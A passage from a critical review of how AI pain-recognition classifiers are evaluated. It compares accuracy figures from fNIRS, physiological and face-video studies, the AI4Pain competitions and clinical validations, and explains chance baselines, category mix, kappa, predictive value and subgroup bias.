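One source of bias remains even when every split is correct. Saeb's group point out that developers have usually looked at all the data, including the people they later hold out, and that what they saw influences their choices. Public datasets spread this problem across teams. Several groups have developed classifiers on the same 65 AI4Pain volunteers, and each can read what worked for the others before starting. Nested cross-validation cannot correct for this because developers make these choices before step 1. The competition's organisers partly avoid the bias by withholding the labels of the 12 test people, although a group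 that small gives an imprecise score. Joseph and colleagues avoided it in their live test by using new volunteers, whose data did not exist when the team designed the classifier.

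## Why accuracy figures from different studies cannot be ranked

Developers usually present a new accuracy figure next to older ones to show progress. Safari and colleagues list their 69.6% accuracy for three categories alongside nine earlier fNIRS results, which range from 43% to 94%. Their list gives each study's number of people, features, type of classifier and accuracy. It leaves out the stimulus, how each team separated training from test data, and whether the team controlled for skin blood flow, although these largely determine what an accuracy figure means.

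The table below adds those details for some of the studies. Pourshoghi and others (2016) had volunteers hold a hand in ice water and trained a classifier to tell low pain from high pain. Lopez-Martinez and others detected pain in 20 people who received shocks (2018) and in another group of 43 (2019). Fernandez-Rojas, Joseph and colleagues (*The AI4Pain Grand Challenge 2024*, 2024) published the first baseline scores for AI4Pain. Khan, Aziz and colleagues (*Empirically Transformed Energy Patterns*, 2025) combined several classifiers on data from the same 65 AI4Pain volunteers. Gkikas, Arzate Cruz and colleagues (*A Lightweight Transformer for Pain Recognition from Brain Activity*, 2026) trained a neural network on their data.

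| Study | People | Stimulus and categories | Chance level | Test people | Control for skin blood flow | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pourshoghi and others, 2016 | 19 | Ice water: low, high pain | 50% | – | – | 94% |
| Lopez-Martinez and others, 2018 | 20 | Shocks: pain, baseline | 50% | – | – | 80% |
| Lopez-Martinez and others, 2019 | 43 | Pain, no pain | 50% | – | – | 81% |
| Fernandez Rojas and colleagues, 2019 | 18 | Heat and cold: mild and severe pain of each | 25% | 5 held out | Filter and PCA | 94.2% |
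| Fernandez-Rojas and colleagues, 2024 | 65 | Shocks: no, low, high pain | 48% | 12 held out | No short channels | 43.3% |
| Khan and colleagues, 2025 | 65 | Same | 33% if balanced | Each person in turn | No short channels | 68.2% |
| The same classifier | 65 | Same | 48% | The same 12 | No short channels | 53.7% |
| Gkikas and colleagues, 2026 | 65 | Same | 48% | The same 12 | No filter, no short channels | 50.0% |
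| Safari and colleagues, 2026 | 65 | Same | 33% | Each person in turn | Filter, no short channels | 69.6% |

A dash marks a detail missing from Safari and colleagues' list. The 50% chance levels are correct only if the categories are equally common. The 48% is what a program would score on the 2024 competition's test set by always answering "low pain".

The studies with 18 and 19 people report the highest accuracy, and the baseline for 65 people is the lowest. But the 2019 team tested its classifier on five people and included no pain-free category, and its 94.2% accuracy may partly reflect stimulus length. Safari and colleagues caution that small samples may inflate accuracy, and that studies can score much higher when they test a classifier on people whose data it was trained on than when they test it on new people.

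### What is inside the 69.6%

Safari and colleagues trained four types of classifier on each of three blood signals: oxyhaemoglobin, deoxyhaemoglobin and their total. The 69.6% accuracy came from a random forest trained on deoxyhaemoglobin. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees. It correctly classified 97.8% of the windows with no pain, 58.3% of those with low pain and 52.7% of those with high pain. The three categories were equally common, so the accuracy is the average of these three figures.

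The 69.6% is only 2.9 points above the 66.7% a program would score by recognising every resting window and guessing the strength of each shock at random. On the shock windows alone, the classifier was right 55.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

That small advantage is probably real, because ten of the 12 combinations of classifier and blood signal scored above 66.7% with all 1,380 features, though none by more than 3.2 points. This suggests frontal fNIRS signals carry a little information about the strength of a shock.

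The team also varied the number of features. The table gives averages across the three blood signals:

| Features | Accuracy | Macro F1 | High-pain recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.3% | 54.7% | 4.2% |
| 100 | 65.9% | 55.3% | 1.1% |
| 500 | 66.1% | 55.6% | 1.2% |
| 700 | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.0% |
| 1,380 | 67.9% | 67.3% | 50.1% |

F1 combines recall with precision, the share of a program's outputs for a category that are correct:

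F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the categories.

With 500 features or fewer, the classifiers missed almost all of the high-pain windows but were only 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than the 700-feature version. They seem to have recognised rest and called nearly every shock "low pain". A program that always did this would have an F1 of 1 for no pain, 0.67 for low pain and 0 for high pain. The average of these, the macro F1, is 55.6%, which is what the team measured at 500 features.

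When the number of features increased from 500 to 700, high-pain recall rose from 1% to 50%, but accuracy rose by only 1.4 points, so low-pain recall must have fallen from roughly 97% to 53%. The classifiers had mostly switched from always guessing "low" to guessing "low" or "high" about equally often.

Safari and colleagues chose 700 features because high-pain recall reached 50% with that number, a result they describe as clearly above chance for three categories. Chance is 33% when a classifier chooses among all three, but once it has recognised that a window is not rest, guessing at random between the remaining two would find 50% of the high-pain windows. The team acknowledges that missing half of these windows rules out clinical use.

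The near-perfect recall for no pain also needs an explanation. For oxyhaemoglobin and total haemoglobin, it was 100% in all 65 people, so the classifiers made no mistakes on 780 resting windows. A classifier that is perfect at this but barely separates mild from severe pain may be detecting the shock itself, the twitching arm or the skin's response. A difference in how the team cut or cleaned the resting and shock windows could also produce a perfect score, which the team could check.

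Four of the five features that most often ranked highest for deoxyhaemoglobin describe how well other channels predict channel 19. That channel was faulty, so the team had replaced its signal with the average of channels 17, 18 and 23. One of the four links channel 17 to channel 19, a connection that the replacement partly created. The team takes the frequent selection of such features as a sign that the replaced channels kept useful information, but that information could only have come from their neighbours.

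### How the mix of categories changes the score

Accuracy depends on how common each category is in the test data:

accuracy = sum over categories of (share of windows × recall)

The same classifier can therefore get a different accuracy when the mix of test recordings changes. Safari and colleagues started with six resting windows, 12 low-pain windows and 12 high-pain windows per person, then added six more resting windows to balance the categories. *Multimodal Model for Automated Pain Assessment* (Vianto, Divakaran and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2024 competition had one resting recording for every 12 low-pain and 12 high-pain ones. Another passage in the paper gives a ratio of about 1:6:6, but the paper's own counts fit 1:12:12. The published test scores are consistent with a total of 300 windows, with 12 at rest and 144 for each strength of shock.

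The next table applies the recalls of Safari and colleagues' best classifier to each mix and compares the classifier with two programs that use no information about pain strength.

| Program | 12 rest, 12 low, 12 high | 6 rest, 12 low, 12 high | 1 rest, 12 low, 12 high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "low pain" | 33.3% | 40.0% | 48.0% |
| Recognises rest and guesses the strength | 66.7% | 60.0% | 52.0% |
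| Safari and colleagues' classifier | 69.6% | 64.0% | 57.2% |

The 69.6% classifier would score about 57% on the 2024 mix of windows if its recalls stayed the same. Nearly half of the 26-point difference between it and the 2024 baseline would therefore come from the mix. The classifier was also trained on data from 64 people at a time, whereas the competition supplied 41 for training.

Khan and colleagues' classifier shows a similar effect in practice. It scored 68.20% when they held out one person at a time, but 53.66% on the competition's 12 test people. The mix of categories could explain much of this gap if the first test was balanced. The smaller training group and the particular 12 people may explain the rest. Depending on which figure a reader used, the same classifier would rank close to the best AI4Pain results or 16 points below them.

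The same team reports 91.41% accuracy in telling no pain from high pain, which is very good if the two categories are equally common. On AI4Pain's original 780 high-pain and 65 resting recordings, however, a program that always answered "high pain" would score 92.3%, so the accuracy figure alone does not show that the classifier learned anything. It probably did, because the team also reports high sensitivity and specificity, and such a program could not achieve both.

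### Three years of the AI4Pain competition

Twelve teams entered the 2024 AI4Pain challenge, which used fNIRS recordings and facial videos. According to the AI4Pain results page, Pooja Prajod's team at the University of Augsburg won with 49.3% accuracy. The team used transfer learning, adapting a network trained on faces during heat pain to the challenge's task. The runner-up, Stefanos Gkikas's team, scored 46.6%.

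A program that always answered "low pain" would have come second with 48%. It would also have beaten the organisers' three baselines, which scored 43.3% with fNIRS, 40.1% with video and 41.7% with both. The winning team beat it by about four windows out of 300.

Vianto and colleagues report a score of 51.33% on the same hidden test set and call it the highest of the competition, although the organisers' ranking does not include it. On the validation data, their program did not recognise a single no-pain window. Changing the training to correct this helped it recognise more of them but lowered its overall accuracy, because no-pain windows made up only 4% of the data. They submitted the uncorrected version. Ranking by plain accuracy on this mix thus rewarded a program that would be useless to a nurse because it labels everyone as being in pain.

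Researchers have continued to use the 2024 test set. In *ReFace*, Gkikas, Fang and colleagues (2026) cut each face video into four quadrants before passing it to a neural network, which scored 56.00% from video alone. They describe this as the highest accuracy among the methods they compared. One earlier network had scored 55.00% from video, and another 55.69% from video and fNIRS together, so only about three windows separate the highest score from the lowest. The test labels are now public, which makes it easier for developers to adjust their programs to these 12 people, knowingly or not. The *ReFace* team reports choosing its final version on the validation data.

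In 2025, the competition switched to skin conductance, pulse, breathing and blood oxygen. AI4Pain (2025) lists 32 teams and 20 submissions. A team from the University of Zaragoza won with 70.11%, and a team from the University of New South Wales and Nagoya University came second with 62.93%. The organisers' best baseline on the same people was 52.30%, about 18 points below the winner, which is too large a gap to attribute to luck alone.

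It is harder to say how good 70.11% is, because the ranking does not give results for each category. The two leading scores correspond to 244 and 219 correct answers out of 348, and the organisers' baseline scores for these people also fit 348. The validation scores fit 432, or 36 windows per person. The test set therefore probably had 29 windows per person instead of 36, which barely affects the margin of error. It matters more which windows were missing:

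- If the 348 windows were split equally among the categories, a program that recognised rest and guessed the strength of the shocks would score 66.7%, so the winner was about 3 points better.
- If the seven missing windows per person were all resting ones, that program would score 58.6%, and the winner was about 11 points better.

The order of the top two is also uncertain. If results from the same person have a correlation of 0.05, the 95% interval around the winner's score extends about 7.5 points on each side, which is more than the 7.2-point gap between the teams. Both programs were tested on the same 12 people, so comparing their results person by person would be more precise, and the organisers have the data to do this.

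The highest of many scores is also usually partly due to luck. If 20 programs were equally accurate and made unrelated errors, the highest score would be about 7 points above their true accuracy. The real gap would be smaller because the programs probably made errors on many of the same people. The AI4PAIN rules also allowed each team up to five attempts on the hidden test set, which increases the chance of a lucky score.

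I3A, the winners' institute, states in *An AI model from Aragon manages to measure pain objectively and inclusively* that the winners' work identified real markers of pain "even in non-communicative individuals". The AI4Pain competition did not test this, because every volunteer was healthy and able to report pain.

In the 2026 AI4Pain competition, entrants had to decide whether each window of signal data contained no pain, hand pain or arm pain. The baseline scored 39.81% on the test people with all four signals and 39.35% with skin conductance alone. With 12 test people, both scores are within the margin of error of chance, which is 33.3%. *An Exploratory Analysis of Pain Localization via Explainable Computational Modeling* (Kyprakis, Gkikas and colleagues, 2026) reports 54.9% on the validation people and 49.1% on the test people. The competition's page says final results were scheduled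 for September.

The winning scores in 2024 and 2025 differ by almost 21 points, but this difference is not a reliable measure of progress because the organisers had changed the signals and probably the mix of categories. Kyprakis and colleagues' 49.1% is about the same as the 2024 winner's score, but it is 16 points above the best score possible on the same data by always giving one answer, while the 2024 winner's score was only one point above that baseline for its own data.

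### Scores that correct for chance

F1 scores can mislead in the same way as accuracy. Kyprakis and colleagues conclude that wearable sensors can reliably detect pain but are poor at locating it, because their classifier had an F1 of 0.815 for detecting pain and 0.552 for telling arm pain from hand pain. For detection, they merged arm and hand pain into one category, which then made up two thirds of the windows of sensor data. A program that labelled every window as pain would have a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 1, so its F1 would be 0.80.

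The classifier looks hardly better than this program, but that impression is wrong too. The paper's results for each category make it possible to reconstruct the number of correct and incorrect answers, and other measures separate the two programs clearly:

| Measure for detecting pain | Kyprakis and colleagues' classifier | Always answers "pain" |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for pain | 0.815 | 0.80 |
| Recall | 76% | 100% |
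| Specificity | 78% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 77% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.51 | 0 |

Balanced accuracy is the average recall across categories. A program that ignores the signals always scores 50% with two categories and 33% with three, however common each category is. Cohen's kappa here measures how much the classifier agrees with the reference standard beyond chance.

By these measures, the classifier detects something, but not reliably. It missed 24% of the painful windows and gave false alarms in 22% of the resting ones. When it correctly recognised a window as painful, it picked the right site about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Locating pain was therefore harder than detecting it, but the 26-point gap between the two F1 scores is a poor measure of how much harder, because the scores have different baselines, 0.80 and about 0.50.

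By contrast, accuracy made Vianto and colleagues' program look better than it was. Its accuracy was 62.67% on the validation participants, but its balanced accuracy was only about 43% and its kappa was 0.28. Its AUCs were between 0.54 and 0.61, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Kappa makes it somewhat easier to compare studies with different numbers of categories. The 80% that Lopez-Martinez and others reported for two categories corresponds to a kappa of 0.60 if the categories were balanced, and Safari and colleagues' 69.6% for three corresponds to 0.54. A ten-point gap in accuracy becomes a small difference. But kappa also depends on the mix of categories, as the same three programs show:

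| Program | Balanced accuracy (any mix) | Kappa, equal categories | Kappa, 1 rest, 12 low, 12 high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "low pain" | 33.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Recognises rest and guesses the strength | 66.7% | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Safari and colleagues' classifier | 69.6% | 0.54 | 0.20 |

The last figure assumes that when the classifier mislabelled a shock, it chose the other strength of shock and not "no pain".

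Balanced accuracy stays the same when the mix of categories changes, but it can hide an easy category. Safari and colleagues' 69.6% is a balanced accuracy, and it looks respectable mainly because one of the three categories was rest, which is easy to identify. Recall for each category shows this. A full table of outputs against the reference standard is better because it also shows which mistakes the program made. Calling severe pain "no pain" is worse than calling it "low pain", but recall counts the two mistakes equally. Some researchers use weighted kappa, which penalises larger mistakes more heavily, but they have to choose the weights.

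None of these measures can correct for a confound. If a classifier recognises shocks by arm twitching, its recall, balanced accuracy and kappa will all be high. Measuring recall for painless shocks would expose the problem, but AI4Pain has no painless shocks.

The safest way to compare two classifiers is to run both on the same windows from the same people, with the same training data. The studies by Khan and colleagues and by Safari and colleagues came close, since both held out each of the same 65 volunteers in turn. Their results differ by 1.4 points, which could easily come from choosing different resting windows.

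### A pooled accuracy of 98%

Huo, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Application of AI in Multilevel Pain Assessment Using Facial Images*, reviewed 45 reports on programs that judge pain from pictures of faces. The accuracies ranged from 27% to 99%. The team could pool only six of the reports in a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies into one estimate. The combined sensitivity and specificity were both 98%.

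All 45 reports had a high risk of bias in at least one domain, such as the choice of participants or the analysis. Pooling reduces random error because chance differences between studies tend to cancel out, but it cannot remove an error that the studies share. If several teams include neighbouring frames from the same video in both the training and the test data, their results will be too high, and so will the pooled result. The pooled result will also have a narrow confidence interval, which makes it look more trustworthy. The interval can be narrower still if the analysis counts thousands of frames from a few dozen people as independent cases.

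Programs that read faces in the AI4Pain videos have scored between 40% and 56% on the 12 test people. These scores cannot be fairly compared with 98% either, since AI4Pain has three categories and many volunteers may hardly have changed their expression during a mild shock. But the gap makes it implausible that the 98% figure, which describes how well six such programs did on their own test data, also describes how well they detect pain in general.

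### What the reporting standards ask for

Researchers and journal editors have written three guidelines that would make many of these problems visible. TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a 27-item checklist for reports on models that predict a diagnosis or outcome. Authors should describe where their data came from and how they defined and measured the outcome, chose the sample size, and divided the data for training and testing. They should also explain any method used to balance the categories and give confidence intervals with their results. A paper that followed the checklist would state whether an accuracy came from 12:12:12 or 1:12:12 windows.

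STARD-AI (2025) covers studies that compare an AI system's diagnoses with a reference standard. Its 40 items include how the developers collected, labelled and divided the data, and whether they set the cut-off in advance. Another item is a table of the system's outputs against the reference standard. Readers could use it to calculate recall, balanced accuracy and kappa, as they can for the validation results of Vianto and colleagues' program.

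PROBAST+AI (2025) is for people who assess studies, such as systematic reviewers. It has separate questions for building a model and for testing it, grouped into four domains: participants and data sources, predictors (the model's inputs), outcome, and analysis. A reviewer who applied it to a typical AI4Pain study would probably raise concerns in several domains. The participants are healthy adults, although the developers propose the classifier for patients who cannot speak. The "no pain" label comes from periods of rest. Some developers choose the best of many versions by testing them on the same people who provide the final score.

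Under TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI, authors describe what they did, so a team can follow both guidelines fully while comparing painful shocks only with rest. PROBAST+AI goes further because a reviewer must judge whether the participants, inputs and outcome suit the intended use. However, the reviewer needs to know enough about pain research to notice that a painless control stimulus is missing.

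## From healthy volunteers to patients who cannot report pain

Developers propose pain classifiers for patients who cannot report pain, but usually train and test them on people who can. For example, in a news release about the winners of the 2025 AI4Pain competition, I3A describes the winning classifier as a single biomarker that gives pain an objective value, and says this would be especially important for people with communication difficulties. The evidence is an F1 score of 0.84 in validation on the competition's healthy volunteers.

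The release also cites differences in people's pain thresholds and in how cultures show pain as reasons to want an objective tool. They are equally good reasons to expect a tool built on 65 volunteers from one laboratory to do worse elsewhere. External validation, which tests a finished classifier in another place, under another protocol or on another patient group, can measure how much worse it does.

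### What changes between the laboratory and the ward

AI4Pain's volunteers sat comfortably with both arms resting on a table, and their average age was 29, according to Kyprakis and colleagues. Very little of this applies to the patients whom developers have in mind:

| | AI4Pain volunteers | Patients who cannot report pain |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 17 to 52 | Often newborns or older adults |
| Brain | Healthy | Immature, injured, sedated or affected by dementia |
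| Pain | Ten-second shocks | Often hours or days, from wounds, joints or organs |
| Pain-free recording | One minute of rest | Possibly none |
| Movement | Arms at rest | Restless, turned by nurses, or paralysed by drugs |

Brain injury is a particular problem for fNIRS and fMRI because both depend on neurovascular coupling, the link between brain activity and local blood flow. Ageing, stroke, head injury and sedatives can weaken or delay the blood-flow response, and in badly injured tissue the vessels may narrow instead of widening. A classifier trained on healthy people could then miss a response to pain. Injury can also change the path of the light used in fNIRS. Blood that collects under the skull absorbs so much near-infrared light that some portable devices use this absorption to detect bleeding.

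A classifier trained on brief pain can also do poorly on long-lasting pain. *Few-Shot Learning for Personalised Automated Pain Assessment* (Hihn, Eisawy and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Ricken and others trained a classifier on short painful stimuli and tested it on long ones from the same database. Using skin conductance to detect heat pain, it told pain from no pain with 53.2% accuracy, little better than guessing. Accuracy rose to 59.6% when Ricken's team searched each long recording for the segment most similar to the short examples. These tests took place in a laboratory, and a hospital ward would add other difficulties.

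Many classifiers compare each recording with the person's own pain-free resting values. A patient in constant pain has no such values, and this may be the hardest problem to fix.

### Studies of patients who can report their pain

Most of this research has not involved patients. *Pain assessment using physiological responses/markers in different types of pain*, a 2026 review, counted 36 papers that used machine learning to assess pain. Twenty-six dealt with acute pain, seven with pain during or after surgery, two with chronic pain, and one with both acute and chronic pain.

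*Pain Recognition With Electrocardiographic Features in Postoperative Patients* (Kasaeyan Naeini, Subramanian and colleagues, 2021) was one of the first studies in patients recovering from surgery. The researchers recruited 25 patients at the University of California, Irvine, and excluded anyone who had dementia or could not communicate. Patients rated their pain from 0 to 10 during electrical stimulation of the skin and while walking, coughing, sitting or lifting their legs. A classifier then used the timing of their heartbeats to distinguish ratings of 0 from each of four bands of higher ratings.

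The team excluded two patients with missing recordings, three with irregular heartbeats and one whose ratings all fell in one band. It tested the classifier on each of the other 19 in turn. The last column of the table shows the score a program would get by always answering "pain", calculated from the team's count of ratings.

| Ratings compared with 0 | Best classifier, eight features | Always answers "pain" |
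|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 67.0% | 70.6% |
| 3 to 4 | 84.8% | 79.6% |
| 5 to 7 | 76.2% | 71.3% |
| 8 to 10 | 63.9% | 67.3% |

The classifier was more accurate than this program by about five points in two comparisons and less accurate by about three in the others. The comparison is rough, because the team averaged accuracy over patients whose mix of ratings differed. Still, it gives little reason to think that the classifier could detect these patients' pain from heartbeats alone. The classifier did worst on the most severe pain, which a nurse would least want to miss. The team attributes this to the small number of high ratings.

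*Multimodal Pain Recognition in Postoperative Patients* (Subramanian, Cao and colleagues, 2025) comes from the same group and studies the same patients with more sensors, so it is not an independent test. The researchers excluded three patients who moved too much and two who wore the sensor wristband on an arm receiving intravenous medication. For the remaining 20, they combined heart, facial-muscle, skin-conductance and breathing signals. Balanced accuracy in distinguishing pain from baseline was 82% for mild pain, 86% for moderate pain and 75% for severe pain.

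These numbers are much better, but there are three reasons for caution. The combined classifier's scores were identical to those of the heart signal alone, so the other sensors added nothing. The team published only its best configuration for each sensor. The options it describes allow 96 combinations per sensor, which makes a lucky result likely with only 20 patients. Breathing was the best single signal, at 83% on average, but walking or coughing changes breathing whether or not it hurts. If most ratings of 0 came from quiet moments, the classifier may have detected effort rather than pain.

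Surgery can also be a confound. In *Novel Analgesic Index for Postoperative Pain Assessment*, Choi, Yim and colleagues (2021) recorded six minutes of patients' finger pulse before an operation, when they had no pain, and again afterwards, when they did. By the second recording, the patients had also received anaesthetics, lost blood and probably been given opioids. A classifier could separate the recordings by detecting any of these. Patients who wake without pain because of a nerve block would be a better comparison than patients before surgery, since they too have had an operation.

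A classifier that works during an operation may not work after it. *Machine learning based quantitative pain assessment for the perioperative period* (2025) found that the most important pulse-wave features under anaesthesia, such as skewness, differed from the most important ones after patients woke up.

Newer datasets include pain that researchers did not cause. Gouverneur and colleagues' PainMonit dataset, presented in *An Experimental and Clinical Physiological Signal Dataset for Automated Pain Recognition*, contains recordings of 55 healthy people exposed to heat and 49 people during physiotherapy. Developers could train a classifier on the heat recordings and test it on the physiotherapy recordings to measure how much accuracy it loses between the laboratory and the clinic. Hihn and colleagues list accuracies of 87 to 94% for PainMonit, all from the heat experiments.

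Toktay, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal insights into diverse pain experiences*, recorded EEG and other signals from 93 people with headache, menstrual pain, back or neck pain, or no pain. These kinds of pain are more realistic than electric shocks, but the study compares different people instead of the same person with and without pain. A classifier could therefore identify many cases of menstrual pain, for example, by detecting signs that the person is a woman.

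### Moving a classifier between hospitals

The strongest external validation so far comes from Ding, Liu and Zhang (2026), *Pain Reassessment from Pulse Waveforms with Language Model Explanations*. They used finger-pulse recordings from 21,514 adults in two American databases, one of intensive-care patients in Boston and one of emergency patients at Stanford. Each recording covered the minute before a patient told a nurse whether they were in pain. They trained classifiers on each database, fixed the cut-off, and tested them unchanged on new patients from both.

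| Test patients | Trained on | Recall | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,421 in emergency care | Emergency care | 73% | 63% | 68% |
| 2,421 in emergency care | Intensive care | 71% | 64% | 68% |
| 484 in intensive care | Intensive care | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 484 in intensive care | Emergency care | 67% | 71% | 69% |

Changing hospitals lowered balanced accuracy by at most four points, even though one hospital recorded pain in words and the other in numbers. This is good evidence that the pulse carries some information about pain, or about something that accompanies pain in both places. After the move, a control based only on whether and when an earlier recording existed did hardly better than a constant score, so the timing of nurses' checks does not explain the result.

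But the classifiers were not accurate enough to rely on. After the move, about 43% of the patients they labelled pain-free had reported pain. Their accuracy was 68 to 69%, compared with 61 to 64% for always answering "pain". The team also looked at the test patients' results before choosing the final classifiers and cut-offs, so it calls these figures descriptive.

The team also had to discard 44% of otherwise usable pain assessments because the recordings failed quality checks. Of 33 accepted signals that the team compared with the heart's electrical signal, four still gave a pulse rate 46 to 82 beats per minute too low, probably because the software had missed beats. One faulty recording had a quality score of 0.975 out of 1.

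All of these patients could report their pain, and Ding and colleagues write that those who cannot will need a separately justified reference standard.

### Tools tested on patients who cannot report

Brain-signal classifiers are further from use in patients who cannot report pain than pulse classifiers are. Developers tested the AI4Pain fNIRS classifiers only on healthy volunteers, and the EEG template for newborns suits only procedures that happen at a known moment, such as a heel prick. No fNIRS or EEG pain classifier appears to have been tested on adults in intensive care or adults with advanced dementia or a disorder of consciousness.

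Programs that read faces have come closer to use with these patients because a camera is easy to bring to the bedside. PainChek, a phone app registered as a medical device in Australia, analyses the face of a person with dementia and combines the result with a carer's checklist of other signs. Its developers validated it against the Abbey Pain Scale, on which an observer rates the person's behaviour. In a pilot feasibility study, Bellal and others (2024) calibrated NEVVA, a camera-based device, against expert assessments of 30 intensive-care patients who could not communicate.

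Both teams tested their tools on the patients they were meant for, but a tool that agrees with observers may miss what the observers miss. Dabbagh and Madadi (2026), commenting on a face-reading system for recovery rooms, likewise argue that agreement with existing measures is not enough and researchers must also establish what the program's outputs mean.

*Beyond the Pain Scale* (Cole, 2026) describes new face-reading software from the University of Virginia for infants, people with dementia and patients with breathing tubes. Its developer, Cori Espelien, still has to test it in clinical settings.

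### Personalisation needs labels

Developers can also tune a classifier to each person. Hihn and colleagues tested few-shot learning, in which a program adapts to someone new from a few labelled examples. Their program averages the person's examples of each pain level into a prototype, then assigns each new recording the pain level of the closest prototype. Without examples from the new person, it uses prototypes from other people.

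The team used skin conductance and heart signals from three groups of healthy volunteers exposed to heat, and held out each volunteer in turn.

| Dataset | Categories | Guessing | No personal examples | With personal examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioVid | 5 | 20% | 35.49% | 40.06% |
| SenseEmotion | 4 | 25% | 41.88% | 44.08% |
| BioVid | 2 | 50% | 85.75% | 86.25% |
| SenseEmotion | 2 | 50% | 82.37% | 83.43% |
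| PainMonit | 2 | 50% | 90.47% | 91.25% |

Personal examples helped most with grading pain, the difficult task, and hardly at all with telling strong heat from none. On BioVid, 91 to 98% of volunteers benefited, depending on the number of examples. F1 rose by 0.17 to 0.19 for the three middle categories but fell by 0.13 for "no pain". A classifier that grades pain better but recognises its absence less well could be a poor choice for a ward where most patients are comfortable.

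The improvement is uncertain because the team tested the two versions on different sets of recordings. The team also chose the personal examples at random, so some may have come from later in the session than the recordings they helped to classify. The version without personal examples had an advantage too, because the team scaled each volunteer's signals using all of that person's recordings, including later ones.

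"A small number" of examples can still be a lot for a patient. Ten examples of each of BioVid's five categories come to 50 labelled recordings, half of what the database holds for one person. Forty of them come from heat at or above the person's pain threshold.

A non-verbal patient cannot provide such labels, or even the pain threshold and tolerance that set BioVid's heat levels. To repeat the experiment, researchers would have to apply painful heat dozens of times to someone who could not object, without knowing how much it hurt. Nurses could instead label routine events, such as suctioning and rest, but a classifier trained on those labels might learn to recognise suctioning rather than pain.

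Methods that adapt without labels are more promising. Hihn and colleagues describe a system by Fang and others that adjusted to new people in BioVid using their unlabelled signals, and was only two percentage points less accurate than methods that used labels. A method by Sharafi and others adapts to a short video of the person's neutral face, which assumes that someone can find a pain-free moment to film.

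Ding and colleagues gave their classifier an earlier pulse recording from the same patient, made up to four hours before, without its pain rating. They looked at 217 pairs of moments from 145 emergency patients who had reported pain at one moment and none at the other. The classifier from intensive care gave the painful moment the higher score about 72% of the time. When the team removed the earlier recording but kept its timing, this fell to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

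A patient who cannot speak could supply an earlier recording as easily as anyone else. But that recording is less informative if the patient was in the same pain then, so the method may fail where it is most needed. The pairs also came from a small minority of patients whose reports changed within four hours, so they provide little evidence about people with constant pain.

### What a positive result means

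Suppose a classifier has a recall of 70% and a specificity of 80%, slightly better overall than the pulse classifiers achieved in a new hospital. The share of its alarms that are correct depends on how many patients on the ward are in pain. The table shows its expected results for 100 patients on a ward where half are in pain and 100 on a ward where a tenth are.

| | 50 in pain | 10 in pain |
|---|---|---|
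| Correct alarms | 35 | 7 |
| False alarms | 10 | 18 |
| Alarms that are right | 78% | 28% |
| Patients in pain with no alarm | 15 | 3 |
| Pain-free patients with no alarm | 40 | 72 |
| "No pain" outputs that are right | 73% | 96% |

Precision, which medical papers call positive predictive value, is the share of alarms that are correct. It falls from 35 out of 45 to 7 out of 25 with the same classifier because the second ward has far more pain-free patients who can set off false alarms. Ding and colleagues report a positive predictive value of 78% for both of their transferred classifiers, but more than 60% of those patients were in pain. On a ward where 10% were in pain, about 18% of the alarms from the intensive care classifier would be correct.

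Continuous monitoring multiplies the errors. A classifier that judges consecutive ten-second windows makes 360 judgements an hour. At 80% specificity, it would raise about 72 false alarms an hour for a pain-free patient. Developers can require several positive windows in a row before raising an alarm, but this helps less if the cause of the false alarm, such as a fever, lasts for hours.

### Missed pain and needless opioids

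Whether 28% is high enough to act on depends on how harmful it is to undertreat or overtreat pain. *Physiological framework for non-invasive detection and objective nociception activity in communicative patients* reports that poor pain relief can cause harmful stress responses and slow recovery, while too many opioids bring serious side effects and a risk of addiction. *The impact of analgesic on EMG and other biosignals* says that patients who have difficulty communicating face a high risk of both undertreatment and overtreatment.

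A simple rule makes the trade-off explicit. Let p be the probability that the patient is in pain, U the harm of leaving pain untreated and N the harm of a needless dose. Treatment does more good than harm on average when p × U is greater than (1 − p) × N, which means when

p > N / (N + U)

If untreated pain is twice as harmful as a needless dose, the threshold for treatment is a 33% probability of pain. On the ward where half the patients are in pain, the classifier is useful because a positive result raises that probability to 78% and a negative one lowers it to 27%. On the ward where a tenth are in pain, even a positive result raises it only to 28%, so the classifier should not change any patient's treatment.

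If untreated pain is four times as harmful as unnecessary treatment, the threshold drops to 20%. On the first ward, the probability of pain is now above 20% even after a negative result, so everyone should be treated whatever the output. On the second, treatment should now depend on the output. If a developer reports only accuracy, a hospital can't tell whether the output should affect treatment.

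The harms also vary between patients. Opioids slow breathing, which is more dangerous for a newborn or a frail older person breathing unaided than for an adult on a ventilator. If an alarm leads to something milder than an opioid, such as a check by a nurse, a change of position or paracetamol, false alarms do less harm and a lower threshold makes sense. But nurses have limited time, and staff who face dozens of false alarms a shift may begin to ignore the alarms.

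### Differences by age, sex and skin tone

A classifier that works on average can still fail a particular group. Autonomic responses change with age, and women in Rolke and colleagues' study felt pain from milder stimuli than men did. Melanin absorbs light, so optical sensors may receive a weaker signal through darker skin. Labels can also be biased. Subramanian and colleagues cite research in which doctors were more likely to underestimate pain in Black patients, and a classifier trained on such ratings would learn the same bias.

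Few studies have tested these differences. Ding and colleagues describe their patients' age, sex and race in detail, but report accuracy only for all patients combined. Their emergency data could support a comparison by sex. If the test patients had the same sex ratio as the whole database, about 1,320 were women and 1,100 were men, enough to detect a gap in recall of roughly five percentage points.

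The intensive-care data are too small to show much about how accuracy varies by race. About 9% of patients were recorded as Black, which would be around 42 of the 484 test patients, perhaps 25 of them in pain. With 25 patients, a recall of 70% would have a margin of error of about 18 points either way, so the classifier could miss pain much more often in Black patients than in white patients without the study detecting it. The study also relies on recorded race and ethnicity, which are poor substitutes for measured skin tone.

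The studies of 20 patients at Irvine were too small to detect such differences. To find them, researchers would have to recruit enough people from each group and report recall and specificity separately for each. A single cut-off may produce more false alarms in one group and more missed pain in another, even when overall accuracy is the same in both.

### A validation that would count

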